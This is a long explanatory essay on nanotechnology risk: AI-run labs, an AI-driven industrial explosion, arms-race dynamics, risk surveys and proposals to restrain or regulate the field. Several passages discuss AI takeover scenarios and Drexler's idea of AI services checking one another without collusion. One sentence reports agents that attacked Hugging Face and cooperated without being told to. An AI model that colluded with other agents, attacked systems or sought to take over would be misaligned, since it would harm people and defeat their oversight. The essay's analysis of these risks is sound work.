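Automated laboratories have a mixed record. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 planned inorganic compounds in 17 days with little human help. The following year, chemists who had re-examined the results argued that the lab had made no new materials and that its software had analyzed many of the X-ray measurements incorrectly. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly, but identifying the products was harder.

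In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, a language model, had planned robotic laboratory experiments that cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent. The experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, far faster than people could have managed. This supports Kokotajlo's view that laboratories need not run at human speed. But the gain came from doing many more experiments, and the AI used equipment that people had already built.

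Anthropic's September 2026 announcement is harder to judge. The company said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude built on laboratory work that people had already done. Either way, finding a natural enzyme is a different task from designing a new molecular machine.

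AI has advanced further in fields where answers are easy to check. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but it cannot check whether a gear a few nanometres wide works if nobody has built it. This makes a sudden breakthrough in mechanosynthesis less likely than recent progress in mathematics might suggest, though much better simulation would make molecular designs easier to check.

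Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes making such arguments more precise. A researcher would define one technology exactly, specify the number and speed of the AI workers and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long they would take. titotal suggested something similar to Kokotajlo, who liked the idea, but both said they lacked the energy to do it. Until someone does this analysis, estimates of a few years and estimates of several decades are both guesses.

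### Industry first, molecules later

The number of experiments matters less if AI can build more laboratories. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a British research group, describe how AI might expand industry first and reach atomically precise manufacturing last. Their scenario has three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, telling each person what to do and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
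2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. With today's physical technology, they estimate, such an industry could copy itself about once a year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.
3. Machines at the molecular scale take over production, and the amount of physical labour available eventually doubles in days.

In the second stage, a whole industry reproduces itself, as Joy's robot species would. Binder reached a similar figure by another method, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. From these he calculated how long a set of mines, power stations and factories would need to produce another set of the same size if labour cost nothing. According to Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the answer is roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

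If industry doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years. An AI that needed a thousand times as many experiments as people have done could then run them. Atomically precise manufacturing is therefore much more plausible in the long run than titotal's estimate for human science implies, even if reasoning cannot replace experiments.

The estimates assume that AI can do all the thinking and robots all the physical work. If some step still needs people, such as repairing a machine in an awkward place or approving a mine, it will slow the rest, as human review has slowed the release of AI-written software. Tables of existing industry also don't show how long it would take to design robots that can do every job. Annual doubling is better read as a speed that a fully automated economy might reach than as a forecast for the next few years.

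MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry more about the pace of events than their order. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and they list nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that might arrive in that time. Laws and treaties would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat takeover by an AI and takeover by whoever controls one as separate dangers, and molecular machines could be used in either.

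If industry expands first, AI systems or their owners would probably not need molecular machines to defeat humanity. They would already run the mines, the factories and perhaps the armies by the time such machines worked. Kokotajlo likewise told titotal that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. People would have years of visible warning, since nobody can hide an economy that doubles every year. They might still lose control gradually and without violence, by coming to depend on the machines.

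AI might instead develop advanced nanotechnology before industry expands, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Davidson and Hadshar note that growth could then be faster. As before, this scenario depends on how few experiments an AI would need.

### Drexler's view of AI

AI seems to offer the best chance of realizing Drexler's original idea. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, a recent essay that appears to be his, presents atomically precise fabrication mainly as an opportunity. It predicts treatments that act on individual cells, spacecraft that cost a tenth as much or less, and enough renewable energy and carbon capture to restore the atmosphere within decades. Laboratory evidence supports the title's claim for proteins, but AI has not yet removed the main obstacle to diamondoid machinery, the lack of working reactions.

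Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky about what kind of AI would design molecular machines. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI could be a large set of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops, rather than a single agent with its own plans. One service might propose a molecular machine and another might simulate it, but neither would have plans for using it. His *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) adds that people could make AI systems with different training check one another's work, and that such systems would not by default cooperate against people.

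The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being told to, which shows that separation between agents has to be designed and checked. The episode doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, though, because the agents came from one developer and were working on the same test. Customers want AI agents that pursue long tasks on their own, so developers are selling them, and these agents are less like the services Drexler described than the AI of 2019 was. If his approach did work, an AI would be much less likely to build molecular machines for its own ends, but the people who commissioned the designs could still use the machines as weapons.

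## How likely is a nanotechnology catastrophe, by accident or as a weapon?

A catastrophe from molecular machines is unlikely before 2040, mainly because the machines will probably not exist by then. Estimates for the rest of the century are only guesses. In the best-known survey, from 2008, the median answers were a 5 per cent chance that nanotechnology weapons would wipe out humanity by 2100 and a 0.5 per cent chance that a nanotechnology accident would. The respondents were not a neutral sample, because they were attending a conference on global catastrophes. But most specialists also think people are more likely to do terrible harm with such machines on purpose than by mistake.

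### Why weapons worry specialists more than accidents

Grey goo began as a warning about accidents, but Drexler and Freitas both concluded that somebody would have to build it deliberately. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of a sudden end to humanity. He ranked nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and accidental grey goo lower still. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

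A weapon also needs less technology than grey goo, because a stationary factory could make weapons in huge numbers. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who co-founded an American advocacy group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave the examples of mosquito-like machines that inject poison and objects that change the local climate by concentrating sunlight. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be especially worrying.

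Phoenix still thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo one day, but he and Drexler both expected the technology to bring other dangers first.

### Could a small group do it?

Joy called the danger from small groups "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Inspectors can watch the large plants that nuclear weapons require, but a replicator would need common elements and a design, which is easy to hide and costs almost nothing to copy. If the machines multiply by themselves, a group that can make one doesn't need a factory to make a billion. Joy foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* opens with that passage.

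However, instructions are seldom enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but hurt nobody, because it had grown a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. The chemistry of nerve gas had been in print for decades, but the cult lacked the skills to make and spread the gas well.

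Building an early molecular factory would take much more skill than making nerve gas. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) thought it foolish to expect a small team to build one soon, and expected a serious project to cost billions of dollars. Joy's argument becomes stronger only once such factories are on sale, because the machine would then do the skilled work and a buyer might need only a design file.

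Even then, some weapons would require materials that a molecular factory could not make. Such a factory rearranges atoms and cannot turn carbon into uranium, so a group with cheap centrifuges would still have to find uranium.

American University's *The applications and implications of nanotechnology* points to a website with instructions for building a DNA nanotechnology laboratory for under $500. Folding DNA into shapes is a long way from making a weapon, so the low price is weak evidence for some writers' view that present-day nanotechnology already gives small groups dangerous abilities.

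### How an arms race might start

Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was more worried about governments. He argued that either factories that copy themselves or military industries run by AI without people would make a confrontation between equals unstable. His paper also contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

His first reason was speed. Suppose each side's factories double every τ hours and one side starts d hours late. Until materials run short, the early side has 2^(d/τ) times as many factories. Gubrud thought the doubling time might be as short as 15 minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would have one-sixteenth as many factories as its rival. He thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

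The lead would not last, because the other side could catch up once the leader ran out of materials or energy, perhaps within hours. This makes matters worse, since the leader would have only a short time to use its advantage, and each side would know that the other was making the same calculation.

How much a head start matters depends on the doubling time. Phoenix spoke of a factory that copies itself in a day, which would give a billion factories in a month. At that rate, a country that started a week late would have its factories outnumbered 128 to one. If an automated industry took a year to double, as some economists estimate for robots and ordinary factories, a month's delay would leave a country only about 6 per cent behind. Gubrud himself expected the first molecular systems to be slower than mature ones and to need special equipment. If years passed between the first factories and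 the fast ones, governments would have time to negotiate.

Gubrud's second reason was that nobody would know how strong anyone else was. Inspectors can count missile silos and submarines, but not weapons that exist only as designs and that a factory could produce overnight. He called these arsenals "virtual". A government that cannot measure its rival's strength may assume the worst and build more weapons than it needs.

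The third reason was that striking first would bring an advantage. Missile submarines helped to keep the peace in the Cold War because neither side could find them all, so neither could escape retaliation. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to reveal submarines throughout the oceans. Rival machines would then mingle in the sea and in orbit, with smaller gaps between them as their numbers grew. A projectile travelling at a kilometre a second crosses ten metres in a hundredth of a second, so whichever side fired first, everywhere at once, would destroy much of the other's force before it could respond.

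CRN made a similar case to a wider public. Its other founder, Mike Treder, added an argument about trade in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He wrote that countries that can make everything they need at home have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours. That is plausible, though trade is a weak guarantee of peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

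The German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, had similar worries that did not depend on assemblers. He examined what armies might gain from ordinary nanotechnology within ten or twenty years, including tiny sensors, guns without metal parts, and armed robots of all sizes that choose their own targets. He expected all of them to cause arms races and proliferation, and thought the robots would add most to the temptation to attack by surprise. The United States was then spending a quarter to a third of its federal nanotechnology budget on military research. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he treated assemblers separately and accepted that they might never exist.

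Altmann was right about small, cheap robots. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, and some can follow a target without a human pilot. But their makers rely mostly on commercial motors, batteries, cameras and silicon chips. As with Joy's forecast about computers, conventional engineering produced the feared ability.

### Reasons to doubt the arms race

HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2008), a Dutch analysis of 59 studies of the future, found it unclear whether nanotechnology would set off an arms race between the major powers, though it expected the balance between countries to change. Margaret Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the idea of a new class of weapons that would transform world politics "remains to be realized".

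Gubrud's own paper gives some of the best reasons for doubt. He expected several countries to reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time, because the cost of being early is so high and the underlying science is public. A leader might be only a few years ahead, while its rivals still had nuclear weapons, and he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. But he thought the fear of being disarmed could start a race even if no country could disarm another.

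Umbrello and Baum argue from the history of earlier weapons. Only ten of some 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. They say that chemical and biological weapons led to no comparable race. The comparison with nanotechnology has two weaknesses. Nuclear weapons are expensive, whereas the worry is that molecular manufacturing would make weapons cheap. And although there was no open race in biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them after signing a treaty against them in 1972, and built a hidden arsenal of the kind Gubrud feared.

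Cheap production also helps defenders. Umbrello and Baum mention better sensors for finding hidden weapons and faster development of vaccines. Gubrud thought that assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population within days. Phoenix nonetheless believed that attack would be much easier than defence, because the possible weapons are so varied and numerous. An attacker can pick whichever weapon the defender has neglected. Shelters, air filters and stores of food partly overcome this problem because they are useful against many weapons.

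A good defence can also provoke rivals. A government with shelters for all its citizens might think it could survive a nuclear war, so its rivals would have reason to fear their construction. Gubrud suggested that the rivals might respond by building many more warheads, conceivably millions.

Joy feared what would happen once many people had the technology, but Phoenix told GiveWell that he had changed his mind and now thought it safer for hobbyists and academics to develop it gradually in public than for a government to do so in secret. With public development, he reasoned, no country would get far enough ahead to frighten the others. Spreading the technology reduces the danger of a sudden military lead but increases the danger from small groups. Which effect matters more depends on how hard the machines are to use, which nobody knows yet.

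### What the surveys found

The most quoted figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008 and asked participants for their best guess of the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
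|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All wars of any kind | 98% | 30% | 4% |

Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but rated the two equally likely to kill everyone. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for a million deaths roughly suggests that they expected about half of AI disasters on that scale to end in extinction, compared with a fifth of those from nanotechnology weapons and a tenth of nanotechnology accidents. The proportion may be lower for weapons than for AI because a weapon's owner usually wants to survive.

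The respondents' estimates seem inconsistent. They put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons at 5 per cent, but from all wars at only 4 per cent. Both figures can be right only if some of the risk from these weapons comes from their use outside wars. More probably, respondents chose each number by feel, without comparing it with the others.

The sample is a bigger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are more likely than most to think such catastrophes probable. They also heard one presentation after another on how billions of people might die, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a magazine report from the conference. In one talk, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix warned that molecular manufacturing might lead to an arms race and a global war. The survey also left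 out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the results "with a grain of salt".

Expertise in nanotechnology did not guarantee good forecasts either. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within thirty years and thought it might take only ten. The first ten years passed without anyone placing a single carbon atom by mechanosynthesis, and the thirty-year period ends in 2033.

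Later estimates are scarce and differ widely. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that nanotechnology would permanently end civilisation within a century at about 0.01 per cent, one five-hundredth of the 2008 median for weapons. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI, nuclear war and disease, but not from nanotechnology. Their estimates for AI depended heavily on who was asked, with a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among generalists with good forecasting records.

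### When might it arrive?

The risk of a nanotechnology weapon depends partly on when the technology to make it arrives. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of atomically precise manufacturing might be possible within a decade, with substantial funding and agreement on how to proceed. The other three specialists expected it to take longer. More than a decade later, neither condition has been met, so the forecast has not really been tested.

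Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the most explicit estimate. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 20 to 70 per cent, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. His definition includes any nanoscale machinery that can make a wide range of products quickly and cheaply, whether or not it resembles Drexler's design. Assuming the technology is possible, his median estimate for its arrival is about 2110. He called these numbers unstable.

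Most of the 4 to 5 per cent depends on AI. Snodin gave a 16 per cent chance that AI as important as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2040. He multiplied this by a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and a 40 per cent chance that such AI would lead to it by 2040, which gives about 3 per cent. The remaining 1 or 2 per cent is the chance that nanotechnology arrives without that help. Someone who put the chance of such AI at 50 per cent would get 10 per cent from the same multiplication.

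Snodin's figures can also be used to check the 2008 survey. If the technology has a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible, and about an even chance of arriving by 2100 if it is, it has a 10 to 35 per cent chance of existing by then. For weapons made with it to have a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, which was the survey's median, the chance of extinction once the technology exists would have to be between one in seven and one in two. Very few people have argued for odds that bad, so the median looks too high unless the technology is likely to arrive much sooner than Snodin thought.

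The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a close observer would almost certainly see dangerous abilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. Phoenix thought a secret project could succeed in as little as ten years and might go unnoticed, because it could hire competent scientists who were not famous enough for their absence to be noticed. The one real case is mildly reassuring, because in 2022 Snodin named the Canadian Bank Note project as one of the main efforts in the field, three years before the project published an experiment.

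### Would the benefits outweigh the danger?

Umbrello and Baum tried to add up the good and bad effects of atomically precise manufacturing, one sector at a time and without numbers.

| Sector | Expected effect | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit | Cheap goods, though extra wealth adds less to happiness as people get richer |
| Environment | Large benefit | Cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
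| Military affairs | Probably a benefit | Precision weapons might replace nuclear ones, but small groups could become more dangerous |
| Surveillance | Unclear | Helps to catch terrorists, and helps dictators |
| AI | Harm, possibly large | Faster computers leave less time to make AI safe |
| Space travel | Benefit | Lighter and cheaper spacecraft |

Two of the benefits look smaller now than they did in 2018. Solar power has become cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants in most of the world without molecular machines. Cheap precision weapons have also spread, but nuclear disarmament has not followed, and China has more than doubled its stock of warheads. The technology would still help with carbon dioxide removal, which remains expensive.

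The sectors also affect one another, and Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that their sum leaves this out. A war between countries with molecular factories would destroy the gains in wealth as well, so even a small chance of one could outweigh several large benefits.

Shvydun and colleagues complain that writing on these risks is mostly old and speculative, and that the writers ignore how the same technology could reduce the risks, for instance by helping doctors develop vaccines against engineered germs. The second complaint is unfair to Umbrello and Baum, who discuss defensive uses at length. But Shvydun and colleagues are right that few of the earlier writers explain how to get from placing a handful of atoms to making visible objects, a step the team considers the main obstacle.

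80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, is unsure whether the technology would do more good than harm. It classes the subject as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It says few people work on the problem and the stakes might be very high. But it also warns that the technology may be impossible, that early work may achieve nothing, and that drawing attention to the technology could speed up its development.

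### Why attention moved to AI

In the online post *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, MichaelA (2020) observed that nanotechnology was among the most discussed threats to humanity until about 2010 and was much less discussed afterwards. He found little public explanation for the change.

Slow progress in the laboratory is the obvious explanation. By 2010, 24 years after Drexler's book, nobody had built even part of an assembler. Progress had been just as slow in 2000, when Joy's essay made the subject famous, but disappointment may have taken time to build up as forecasts like Phoenix's failed one after another. Scientists also had professional reasons to avoid the field. Phoenix told GiveWell that research on molecular manufacturing had begun to harm careers in the mid-1990s, partly because other scientists doubted it could work and partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology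 industry feared that talk of danger would cost them funding.

If MichaelA's date is right, attention shifted to AI too early for rapid progress in AI to have started the shift. The result that convinced many researchers of the power of large neural networks came in 2012, and most of the public noticed only with ChatGPT in 2022. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI since around 2000. Progress in AI better explains why attention stayed on it. People who worried about the future could now study existing AI systems, whereas there was still no assembler to test.

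A third explanation is that AI came to seem likely to arrive before advanced nanotechnology and determine how its risks are handled. According to Umbrello and Baum, Bostrom argued in 2014 that it would be better for AI to come first, because a well-designed superintelligence could manage the risks of nanotechnology. 80,000 Hours doubts that present work on nanotechnology would still be relevant if AI automates research. Drexler moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked mainly on AI. In the discussion below MichaelA's post, he points out that conversations published by Yudkowsky's institute in 2021 often mention nanotechnology, but as a tool that an AI might use rather than something for people to study or influence.

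The most direct evidence supports a fourth reason, which is that people think the danger could be serious and still not need much work yet. In 2019 somebody asked a Facebook group of people interested in such risks why they gave so little attention to nanotechnology. A notable reply repeated Open Philanthropy's view that anyone watching the field would see a sudden advance coming.

These explanations are compatible. Slow progress was probably the main reason people turned away from nanotechnology, and AI then gave them a more urgent subject. The expectation that AI will come first helps to explain why few have returned, even though experimenters have now placed carbon atoms. None of these reasons is evidence that the weapons would be less dangerous if somebody built them. Waiting for warning signs also works only if people are looking for them, and in 2022 Snodin estimated that work on nanotechnology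 strategy amounted to about one full-time person.

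## What was proposed to prevent these dangers, and what was done?

Joy wanted scientists to stop the most dangerous research. Kurzweil wanted to forbid only a few kinds of machine, and Drexler wanted to build defences. Governments did none of this for molecular machines, but they paid for nanotechnology research and regulated the tiny particles that companies were already selling. The idea of stopping dangerous research returned in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own AI training, but President Trump refused to slow the industry down.

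### Giving up the research

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing technologies that were too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy argued that the United States was safer without these weapons because they took enormous effort to create but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them. The decision was followed by treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy hoped that nuclear weapons would be abolished next and that giving up dangerous technologies would become a habit.

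His point about copying applies well to replicators, but Nixon gave up less than Joy's account suggests. Germs act slowly and may drift back over the army that releases them, so generals had little use for them. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Giving up molecular manufacturing could mean giving up cheap goods and new medicines. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on bioengineered treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse the technology.

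The 1972 convention also had no inspectors, so it did little to hinder the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. Jacobstein (2006) writes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that massive violations of the treaty began "even before the ink was dry". In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

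Joy expected verification to be difficult, and wrote that it becomes harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear weapons had been a fairly easy case in 1945, because military and commercial work were separate and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. But private companies would develop molecular machines for sale, so inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer files. Joy proposed new legal protection for trade secrets to make this openness acceptable to companies. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

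The Soviet case partly supports his faith in whistleblowers. Western governments learned the size of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. By then it had been running for about fifteen years.

The treaty on chemical weapons is better evidence that inspectors can police a commercial industry. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Chemical weapons are also easier to police than replicators would be, because inspectors know which chemicals to look for and an army needs tonnes of them.

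### The critics of relinquishment

The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Most of the published replies from technologists were hostile. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* calls Joy's plan "a utopian fantasy" that coercion would turn into a dystopia. It argues that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so nobody could stop every company, government and hidden group from developing molecular machines.

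Nuclear weapons are a less discouraging example than this reply suggests, because so few countries have ever built them. The worry about coercion is more serious because, as Brown and Duguid point out, people who overestimate a threat may come to see civil liberties as a luxury. They also thought that relying on individual scientists to refuse dangerous work was a weak safeguard given the catastrophe Joy described.

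According to the Foresight Institute, the MIT computer scientist Dertouzos objected that people can't judge a technology in advance when they still can't say whether cars have done more good than harm. This is a good argument against giving up a whole field, but a weaker one against banning machines that eat living matter, because people can see that such machines would be dangerous without adding up all the effects of nanotechnology.

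Critics also feared that a ban would leave the field to the worst people. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, argued in its guidelines for the field that if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology anyway. Such a ban would still make accidents less likely. Suppose that, without a ban, 10,000 laboratories would work on replicators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent. If a ban stopped every laboratory but one, the chance would fall to 1 in 10,000, or to 1 in 100 if the remaining laboratory were a hundred times as careless as the others.

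The argument is much stronger for weapons, because a government that cheats, as the Soviet Union did, may get a monopoly. A country deciding whether to join a ban would therefore want to know how quickly it could catch up with a violator, which depends on how much research it has given up.

### Forbidding only the worst machines

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that people should give up some technologies, but he wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment. He thought nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a whole, because it comes from the effort to make things smaller in nearly all engineering. He would instead forbid machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and perhaps any physical replicator that carries its own instructions. Police and regulators would watch for violations, partly by computer surveillance, which he admitted would raise hard questions about privacy.

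Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such measures could work. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers, because programmers had developed something like an immune system against them. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to a replicator that could kill. But antivirus software has usually improved after attacks, and people would have no chance to learn from the first bad replicator if it destroyed the world's plants.

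The detailed version of narrow limits came from the Foresight Institute. Twelve people, including Drexler and Merkle, drafted its guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, a year before Joy's essay. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea back through an early proposal by David Forrest for agreed standards, and from there to Drexler's 1986 book. The main rules in the 2000 version were these:

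- No artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Devices should depend on a fuel, an ingredient or a broadcast signal that nature doesn't supply.
- A device that carries its own plans must encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan.
- Replicating systems should keep records that allow investigators to trace them.
- Only developers who accept the guidelines should have access to the manufacturing technology, though anyone may buy safe products.

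These rules place little burden on honest manufacturers, since a factory doesn't need machines that can work outdoors. The rules are therefore easier to accept than Joy's proposal, but they do little to stop an attacker who wants such a machine. They also don't address the danger that worried Gubrud and Phoenix most, a safe, stationary factory producing enormous numbers of weapons.

The Foresight Institute hoped that scientists would comply voluntarily, as biologists had done. After the invention of genetic engineering in the 1970s, researchers paused certain experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules for the laboratories it funded. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their plans for review too. The NIH could also withhold money from university laboratories that broke the rules, but the institute had no similar power to enforce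 compliance.

Joy took part in a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to buy insurance. Insurers would then charge careless firms more, giving every firm a reason to be careful. This works for ordinary accidents but not for the one Joy feared. Forrest had pointed out, in a paper that Joy cites, that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. An insurer that could pay at most $100 billion would lose the same amount whether an accident cost $100 billion or killed everyone, so its premiums would not reflect the difference.

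By 2006 the guidelines had become a set of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5, so a reckless developer could give itself a 5. Jacobstein, who wrote this version, acknowledges that a determined adversary could get round most guidelines. He also reports that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines harder for people to accept.

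Freitas asked governments to impose an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that could forage and copy themselves on their own, to monitor the Earth's surface by satellite for unexplained heat, and to begin a long research programme to develop defences. He would have allowed computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He exempted purely biological replicators because he thought the NIH's rules already covered them. That exemption now looks like a mistake, since the nearest thing to a dangerous new replicator is probably a mirror bacterium.

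### Defences that might attack what they protect

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that researchers should first test assemblers in sealed laboratories that would let out information but no matter, and would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. He did not expect rules to hold for ever, so the laboratories were meant to buy time to build an "active shield" of tiny machines that would patrol the environment, recognise dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells attack germs.

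Joy's main objection was that the shield might attack the biosphere, like an autoimmune disease. He also compared it to the 1980s American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, whom he quotes, thought a complete defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce far more terrible weapons in the process.

Jacobstein accepts that skilled attackers could turn such a shield on itself, but argues that immune systems are still worth having because animals survive better with them. But when an immune system kills one animal, the rest of the species survives, whereas there is only one biosphere. Engineers could reduce the danger by using defensive machines that cannot copy themselves, mixing several designs, and requiring human permission before an attack. Each precaution has a drawback. Machines that cannot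 copy themselves must be stockpiled in large numbers, and waiting for permission uses up scarce warning time.

Control of the shield would be a political problem even if the shield worked without error. Machines that can find and destroy any replicator on Earth could probably destroy a rival country's factories too. Other governments would have good reason to treat the shield as a weapon and build their own.

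Defence also conflicts with relinquishment, because a country cannot build the shield without mastering much of the technology that Joy wanted to give up, and it would need to do so before any attacker did. Freitas proposed combining a moratorium on free-living replicators with research on countermeasures. This is the most sensible compromise among these proposals, provided that researchers can test a defence without building the replicators it is meant to stop.

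### Governments regulate particles

The US Congress took notice of Joy's fears. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Another clause required officials to consider the possibility of AI "which exceeds human capacity".

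None of this led to controls. An earlier version of the bill included a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version replaced it with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already doing. The resulting review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), observes that people often call for "responsible development" of a technology but seldom define the term. The council defines it as a balance between increasing the benefits and reducing the harm, a definition that would fit almost any policy.

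The British government commissioned the country's main inquiry into nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2003, when newspapers were running many stories about grey goo. Their 2004 report also dismissed that danger and concentrated on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended that regulators treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when companies make it as nanoparticles or nanotubes. It also recommended that factories and laboratories handle these materials as if they were hazardous, and that nobody deliberately release loose nanoparticles into the environment until more research had shown it was safe.

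This made physical sense because chemical reactions happen at surfaces, and a gram of particles 10 nanometres wide has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of particles 10 micrometres wide. Some particles are also small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. Short or tangled nanotubes did not have this effect, so regulators need to know a particle's shape as well as its chemistry.

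Regulation came slowly. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano" in ingredient lists since 2013, and its main chemicals law has required separate safety data for nanomaterials since 2020. These rules don't restrict assemblers. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins, so it probably wouldn't apply to a mechanical replicator, and Jacobstein warned that existing treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular machines.

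Governments were right to deal with particles first, because workers were already breathing them and scientists could measure the effects. But regulating particles did not prepare anyone for replicators, and no government assigned an agency to decide when the danger from them had become real enough to act on.

### Restraint returns with AI

AI developers had already made promises that resembled relinquishment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It weakened that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If every company followed this rule, they could never all pause together, because at most one can be well ahead of the rest.

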